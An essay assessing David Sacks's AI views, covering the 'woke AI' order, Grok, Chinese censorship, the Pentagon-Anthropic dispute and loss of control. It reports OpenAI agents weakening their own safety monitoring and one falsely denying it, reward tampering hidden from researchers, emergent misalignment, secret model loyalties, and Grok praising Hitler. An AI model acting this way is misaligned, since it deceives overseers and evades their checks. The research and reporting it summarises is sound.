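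A truthful answer has to include the history and admit that the rest is uncertain. But "systemic racism" is on the order's list of DEI concepts, and an official who took the list literally could object if the chatbot offered it even as a possible explanation. A vendor worried about such an objection might make the model avoid the term and talk only about income. Every sentence of the new answer could be true, but it would omit the government's part in creating the gap, which would make it closer to Orwellian AI, as Sacks defines it, than the original answer.

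A more generous reading of the order avoids this. The model could satisfy both principles by giving the figures and the history, explaining what people mean by systemic racism and setting out the competing explanations. If the visitor asked for the strongest case that racism is to blame, the model could argue it outright, because the visitor prompted the judgment.

The vendor would still have made a choice. It might get the balanced answer by writing in the system prompt, "Attribute disputed explanations to the people who hold them," but somebody has to decide which explanations are disputed. The vendor should be able to satisfy the order by publishing that instruction where visitors can easily find it. M-26-04 requires less, because its documents go to the agency rather than the visitor and don't have to include the system prompt. A vendor could therefore submit every required document without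 the visitor learning about the instruction.

The Energy Department's test would compare two essays from a model, one blaming systemic racism for the gap and one rejecting that explanation. This is a good way to catch a model that argues more readily for one side than the other, but it can't show which essay has the better evidence. Training a model to be truthful can also make it less neutral, as the experiment by Fulay and colleagues suggests. A developer could work hard on the order's first principle, truth, and end up with a model that an official thinks violates the second, neutrality.

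### Whether the order is government pressure

Critics say the order is an example of the government control that Sacks warns about. In an Associated Press story, Jim Secreto, a former Biden official at the Commerce Department, called it a "softer but still coercive" version of Chinese censorship. He expected companies to censor themselves to keep federal money. After the signing, Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to the heads of the big AI companies and urged them to resist. Criticism has also come from outside the left. Ryan Hauser of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, has criticised the order as government pressure on speech.

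The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and three other civil liberties and technology groups objected mainly to the vagueness of the standard. The June draft used terms such as "objectivity" without telling developers how to measure them, and it let the government use its own tests to judge compliance. EPIC (2026) warned that this could push developers to change their models to suit "the political objectives of a particular administration". A future Democratic administration could do the same by keeping the rules and naming a different example of dogma.

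Neil Chilson, a Republican former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, thinks the critics have misread the order. He says it doesn't even prohibit an ideological agenda and only requires companies to disclose how they deliberately steer a model, which he called "pretty light touch, frankly". He told the Associated Press that nothing in it says companies "have to produce or cannot produce certain types of output". OpenAI's first reaction fits his reading, since the company said it believed ChatGPT was already consistent with the order.

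Chilson is right about the exception for visible judgments, which is the most important difference between this order and a censorship law. But the preceding sentence in the order requires models to be neutral and not to favour dogmas such as DEI, with no exception for openness. The GSA draft of March 2026 removed the exception. For about six months, until the final clause removed the ban, the critics' reading was closer to the contract terms the government was proposing.

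The order also looks bad by the standard Sacks applied to Biden's 2023 order. Trump's order names an ideology and makes contracts conditional on avoiding it. Trump's defenders can answer that asking for neutrality differs from asking for a particular slant. That answer depends on officials being able to recognise neutrality, and Sacks doesn't trust officials of the other party to judge truth.

#### What the courts allow

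The other common defence is that a government may choose what it buys. The law gives this some support, though it treats buying differently from jawboning, in which officials informally pressure private companies. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association alleged that a New York financial regulator had pressed insurers and banks to cut ties with it because of its views on guns. The Supreme Court unanimously held that officials may criticise and persuade, but may not use threats of government action to coerce private companies into punishing or suppressing speech on the government's behalf. It found that the association's allegations, if true, described such coercion.

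Four weeks later the court decided *Murthy v. Missouri*, which grew out of the same dispute over social media that shaped Sacks's thinking. Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users had sued over Biden officials' contacts with the platforms. The justices ruled six to three that the plaintiffs had no standing, because they had not shown that pressure from officials, rather than the platforms' own policies, was likely to cause them future harm. The court did not decide whether the officials had violated the First Amendment, so the case neither confirms nor refutes Sacks's account of the period.

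The government has more freedom to set conditions on speech when it pays for it. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991) the court let it fund family planning services on condition that the funded projects did not counsel patients about abortion. But in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013) the court struck down a rule requiring groups that received federal money to fight AIDS abroad to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. Congress could decide what its money paid for but couldn't use it to control what the groups said outside the programme. Axios reported that the Center for Democracy and Technology, one of EPIC's partners, pointed to this limit on the day Trump signed the order.

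A condition on how a chatbot answers federal employees is probably on the safe side of that line. But the order covers how an LLM is "developed", and companies usually train one model and sell it to everyone. A vendor that retrained its model to please a federal buyer would change the answers the public gets too. It could avoid this with a separate system prompt for government customers. Even the strict March draft provided for testing systems only "as deployed and configured for government users".

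The order would be much harder to defend if an official threatened a company's contract because of something its public chatbot had said, since that would resemble the threats alleged in *Vullo*. Users who suspected such a threat would have the same trouble as the plaintiffs in *Murthy*, because they would have to link the government's pressure to a change in the answers they received. The company could prove this more easily, but it would have to sue one of its largest customers. Critics therefore have reason to worry that companies will comply quietly, even though no contract has been cancelled.

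### Grok

The best test of the order's even-handedness is a case of right-wing bias. On 8 July 2025, two weeks before Trump signed the order, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic comments on X, praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI had recently instructed it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. The company apologised and blamed a faulty update that, for about 16 hours, had made Grok echo extremist posts by X users. Within days, xAI announced a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million.

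The contract is weak evidence of favouritism, because Google, Anthropic and OpenAI got contracts of the same size, the order had not yet been issued, and Musk had fallen out publicly with Trump the month before. The order's omission of Grok is stronger evidence. The order gives three examples of ideology distorting AI, all from the left, including pictures that Google had withdrawn 17 months earlier. It does not mention that Grok praised Hitler in the same month as the order, after xAI had changed the chatbot's instructions on political speech.

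Grok also shows a weakness of disclosure. xAI had published Grok's system prompts since May 2025, after an unauthorised change led the chatbot to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Anyone could read the line about politically incorrect claims, so xAI had a good case that this judgment was "readily accessible" to users. Publishing the prompts helped outsiders work out what had gone wrong, but it didn't prevent the posts. Praise for Hitler would also be hard to reconcile with the truth-seeking principle, which has no exception for disclosure.

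In August 2025, Public Citizen and other advocacy groups cited the order's principles in asking the budget office to keep Grok out of federal agencies. In September, GSA agreed to offer Grok to agencies for 42 cents each. M-26-04 came more than two months later, so no agency yet had to put the principles into its contracts. No company, whatever its politics, is known to have been penalized since, so there is no enforcement record to compare.

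## Is political control a greater danger than AI escaping human control?

The best evidence for Sacks's claim comes from China, where the government already decides what chatbots may say. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to uphold "core socialist values", and usually have to register a chatbot with the authorities before releasing it. Under a technical standard from 2024, each company should draw up at least 500 questions that its model ought to refuse, and check that the model refuses at least 95 per cent of them.

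### How China censors and watches with AI

The effect shows up when researchers ask Chinese and foreign models the same questions. In *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked four Chinese models and five American ones 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek refused to answer 36 per cent of them and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 per cent, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused fewer than 3 per cent. The Chinese models also gave shorter answers and got more of them wrong. One identified Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist.

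A model could pick up some of this from the censored Chinese internet without anyone intending it, much as American models pick up a slant from their training text. But Pan and Xu found that the language of the question mattered less than the model's country of origin, which suggests that developers' choices play a part. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara, 2025) provides more direct evidence by comparing DeepSeek's answers to 646 politically sensitive prompts with the reasoning text it generates first. The answers often left out points about protest or government accountability that appeared in the reasoning. This fits Sacks's definition of Orwellian AI much better than Gemini's pictures did.

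There is also evidence that AI surveillance reduces protest. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman, 2023) matched 9,267 incidents of unrest in China with almost three million government purchasing contracts. Local authorities bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest in their area. Weather that normally brings people out to protest then led to fewer protests in areas that had bought more of it. In October 2025 OpenAI said it had banned an account, apparently linked to the Chinese government, whose user wanted ChatGPT's help with a proposal to check travel bookings against police records and flag the movements of Uyghurs. The proposal suggests that some officials want such a system, though it doesn't show that one exists.

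China censored and watched its citizens long before it had language models, so AI has made an existing system cheaper and more thorough. The American case is harder for Sacks because he worked for the government in question.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American agencies can buy records of people's movements and web browsing from data brokers without a warrant. AI can combine these records into a profile of each person, on a scale no team of analysts could manage. Sacks expects personal assistants to add the most revealing records. In October 2025 Forbes reported the first known federal warrant asking OpenAI for a ChatGPT user's data, in a child abuse investigation. The warrant was part of a search for one suspect, but it showed that investigators can obtain what people tell a chatbot.

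Within weeks of taking office, Sacks's colleagues were using AI to look for unwelcome opinions. Axios reported in March 2025 that the State Department would have AI review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of foreign students to cancel the visas of those who seemed to support Hamas.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was partly about surveillance of Americans. The company had supplied the Pentagon through Palantir, a data analytics firm, since 2024 and signed its own contract in July 2025. It sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use its model, Claude, for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that AI was not yet good enough for such weapons and that surveillance law had not caught up with the technology, according to Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026). *Anthropic clash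 with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026) reports that he called mass surveillance with AI "incompatible" with democratic values.

The Pentagon replied that it did not intend to use AI in either way, but that companies must allow "all lawful purposes", Bond and Brumfiel (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use*. *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the AI Innovation Ecosystem*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that the terms officials offered in private "tell a different story" about the Pentagon's intentions.

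Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, gave the government's reasons on *All-In* in March 2026. After American forces captured Venezuelan President Nicolás Maduro in January, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the military had used Claude in the raid. Anthropic considered the question routine. Michael took it as a warning that a guardrail or refusal might stop the software during the next operation and leave troops at risk, according to Fortune (2026).

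On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. His post called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY", as reproduced in Flux's *The Hegsethian jihad against Anthropic*. Lawfare reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, with a six-month transition. That evening OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal that it said contained the same two limits. In *Secretary of War Tweets That Anthropic is Now a Supply Chain Risk*, thezvi concluded that OpenAI seemed to have accepted wording that Anthropic had rejected as meaningless.

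The courts have split, partly because the government relied on two different laws. In March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the action against Anthropic. The Verge's *Ai vs the pentagon killer robots mass surveillance and red lines* quotes her as writing that punishing the company for drawing public attention to the dispute was "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that a San Francisco federal judge ruled one designation unlawful in August, but that an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one on 25 September.

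The majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) accepted much of Michael's reasoning. Restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The judges rejected the free speech claim because they concluded that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term and not for supporting AI regulation. The technology trade association CCIA objects in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what can count as a supply-chain risk. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

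Sacks missed the *All-In* episode with Michael. Later that month he defended Michael against a conflict-of-interest accusation and called Anthropic "a political operation that's willing to get down and dirty", as Benzinga's *David Sacks Slams Anthropic As 'Ruthless' Amid Pentagon Clash* reports. In these remarks, Sacks criticized the company's tactics but didn't say whether it was right to want a limit on surveillance.

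Sacks could have reasonably defended the Pentagon by arguing that a vendor that decides which lawful orders its software will carry out has the kind of unelected power he dislikes in trust and safety teams. But the Pentagon could have addressed that objection by buying from someone else. It also barred its contractors from using Claude on Pentagon work, and the president told civilian agencies to stop using it too. A cross-party letter published by the Foundation for American Innovation before the designation said that such powers exist to keep out foreign adversaries, and that using them to "penalize a U.S. firm" over its safeguards was a category error. Sacks had good reason to sign it, since he thinks government surveillance is the biggest danger of AI.

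The case shows the administration punishing a company that wanted the government to promise not to conduct mass surveillance of Americans, though it doesn't prove that the government planned to do so. This makes Sacks's fear of surveillance more credible but his view of who is to blame less credible.

### His reasons for discounting loss of control

In 2025 Sacks gave three reasons for thinking that a runaway AI was unlikely or distant. First, an AI "does not come up with its own objective", he says in StationLM's transcript, so a person has to tell it what to do and check the result. Second, he said models were not on a path of recursive self-improvement, in which each generation builds a better one. Third, he said rival companies kept overtaking one another, whereas in the frightening forecasts one model pulled ahead permanently. In an August 2025 post he wrote that "the Doomer narratives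 were wrong" (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*).

The claim about objectives is still mostly true but much less reassuring than it sounds. Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that by mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehavior by its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. In two cases described on 20 October, agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and one falsely denied it. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) adds that OpenAI thought the behavior might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

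People had given these agents their tasks, and the problems came from how the agents carried them out. Worries about loss of control have long rested on that possibility. Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to resist interference, because it can't finish the job if someone stops it. The incidents fall far short of extinction, but they weaken the idea that humans stay in control simply because they write the prompt. Sacks partly anticipated this when he said on the same podcast that an agent with a broad task was more likely to "go off the rails".

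Later evidence has weakened his second reason the most. He doubted that a "virtual AI researcher" was feasible, because choosing what to study and when to change course seemed to need a person. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested part of that skill on eight open-ended AI research tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments for a separate coding agent to run, then drew conclusions from the results. Claude used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task from 24 recruited experts.

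The effect of this on the pace of progress is less clear. Google DeepMind said in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code without speeding up its AI progress significantly, and that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The following month Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the lab, named recursive self-improvement as a major factor in its recent gains, The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, calculated from OpenAI's data that the error of OpenAI's base models in predicting unseen text had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. This acceleration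 doesn't by itself show that AI caused it. Self-improvement has begun, although people are still involved, and Sacks can no longer treat it as absent.

Sacks was right about competition. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have models near the frontier, and Chinese models that anyone can download are some months behind. This competition helps prevent a single group from controlling AI, which is what he fears. It helps much less against an AI that its own developer can't control, because a company afraid of falling behind has a reason to test less and release sooner.

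#### "A panic"

Alarm about AI grew after Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned, saying that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Sacks told CBS News in September 2026 that the alarm was "becoming a panic". Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown across the leading companies, and Trump rejected calls for more oversight, according to PBS News' *Trump pushes back as AI leaders fuel calls* (2026). Hallas (2026) reports in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that Sacks suggested Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated".

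Even if somebody had orchestrated it, the danger might still be real. Sacks has sometimes accepted this. He and the other *All-In* hosts agreed in May 2025 that extinction risk was real, though they thought it had not yet arrived. In June 2026, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*, he described Anthropic's Mythos model as being at the level of a cyber weapon. He also said that there was "very little evidence" of an imminent catastrophe but that "we're open to evidence". OpenAI's disclosures are some of the evidence he was asking for.

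### Ranking the two dangers

Sacks has the stronger case on likelihood, because governments already use AI to censor and watch people, while no AI has escaped human control in a way that threatens humanity. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. About 73 per cent thought authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern. The median respondent also put the chance of AI causing human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, at 5 per cent.

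The severity of the two dangers is a reason to worry more about AI escaping human control. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that AI leads to lasting political control and a 3 per cent chance that it leads to extinction. Political control is ten times as likely, but she should still worry more about extinction if she considers it more than ten times as bad, as most people probably would.

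Extinction is also permanent, while censors can lose power. Google withdrew Gemini's pictures of people within three weeks, and East Germany fell despite a secret police force with well over 100,000 informers. But AI could make a dictatorship last longer by replacing informers and soldiers, who may have doubts or refuse to fire on a crowd. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) counts a dystopia from which humanity can never recover as an existential catastrophe, alongside extinction. The danger Sacks warns of is in the same class as the one he plays down if he means that kind of regime, but not if he means a slanted chatbot.

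Some of the people Sacks accuses of inventing the panic about AI have analyzed the danger of political control in more detail than he has. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), from Forethought, a research group with roots in effective altruism, describes how a leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. It also warns that someone inside a company could train a secret loyalty into a model, and it recommends that outsiders audit models for this. A person can take both dangers seriously, and some precautions, such as these audits, help with both.

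### When safety rules centralise control

Sacks's deeper objection is that trying to keep AI under human control leads to political control of it. This is persuasive when a rule requires approval before release. An official who can stop a release can ask for changes before allowing it, and the company has a strong incentive to agree quietly. China's registration system works this way and enforces a political line. Sacks also argues that new models appear every three or four months while approvals can take years, so big companies with good lobbyists will win.

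He has applied this argument to milder proposals too. In August 2026 he accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices that issue American driving licences. According to Shortform's *Dario Defends Himself, Datacenter Panic, AI Doomer Trap, Senate Toss-Up* (2026), he also criticised a plan that month, supported by Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI, for a regulator modelled on FINRA, the private body that oversees American stockbrokers. Kahn replies in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'* (2026) that many industries thrive under safety regulation. Sacks told the a16z hosts that start-ups are rare in heavily regulated fields such as pharmaceuticals. However, small biotechnology firms discover a large share of new drugs.

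Requiring government approval for AI models need not give officials political control over them. Suppose a regulator could block a model only for failing published tests, such as whether it helps people make biological weapons, and had to defend each refusal in court. It would have little influence over what chatbots tell people about immigration. The risk is greater when the criteria are vague, because a power to block "harmful" models would give officials wide discretion.

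California's SB 53, a disclosure law enacted in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it gives no official the power to approve or refuse a model. Sacks calls such laws a stepping stone, and he has some evidence. By his account, a lawyer who heard Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark speak in 2025 reported that Clark admitted this when taking questions. That is a reason to oppose the next step when somebody proposes it. Disclosure itself makes political instructions harder to hide, and the July 2025 order relies on it for that purpose.

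Sacks prefers product liability to an approval regime, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. He said in September that AI developers should be responsible for their products and would be "liable" if problems arise, according to Rozen (2026), in *Trump adviser Sacks says AI fears driven by 'fear-mongering playbook'*. Lawsuits avoid giving officials a veto, and they suit harms that leave someone able to sue. But they can't compensate anyone for extinction, and a company facing damages larger than its value may take the risk anyway.

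### An AI that has learned to lie

Sacks has connected the two dangers. Benzinga's *David Sacks Backs Elon Musk On AI Bias, Warns Systems Could 'Lie'* reports that Sacks, agreeing with Musk, told a Politico podcast in May 2026 that teaching an AI to lie is very dangerous "because then the AI can lie to us about what it's doing". On this view, a government or company that trains a model to deceive the public also makes the model harder to control.

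Some research suggests that training a model in one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in other ways. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gave a user insecure code without mentioning the flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20 per cent of the time, while the original model almost never did.

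*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that rewarded a model first for flattering users' political views and then for progressively worse cheating, such as altering a checklist to make unfinished work look complete. The researchers later gave the model the chance to rewrite the code that calculated its reward. It did so in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in seven of those it also hid what it had done. A model without this training never rewrote the code in 100,000 trials. Tampering was very rare, and because the model had also practised other kinds of cheating, the experiment doesn't show that political flattery alone leads to a cover-up.

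The worry that a slanted model will learn to deceive its makers applies to models whose developers train them to deny what they have otherwise learned, and the clearest examples are Chinese. A model that leans left because its training text did is not lying in any useful sense. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt and colleagues, 2026) found that Alibaba's Qwen3 models often gave false answers about the Tiananmen Square protests but occasionally gave correct ones, so they still had the knowledge. The study used these models to test methods for detecting lies and drawing out the truth, which safety evaluators also need to catch an agent that hides its actions. Sacks's remark is therefore a good argument for letting outside evaluators examine models, but four months later he attacked a proposal to put them inside AI companies.
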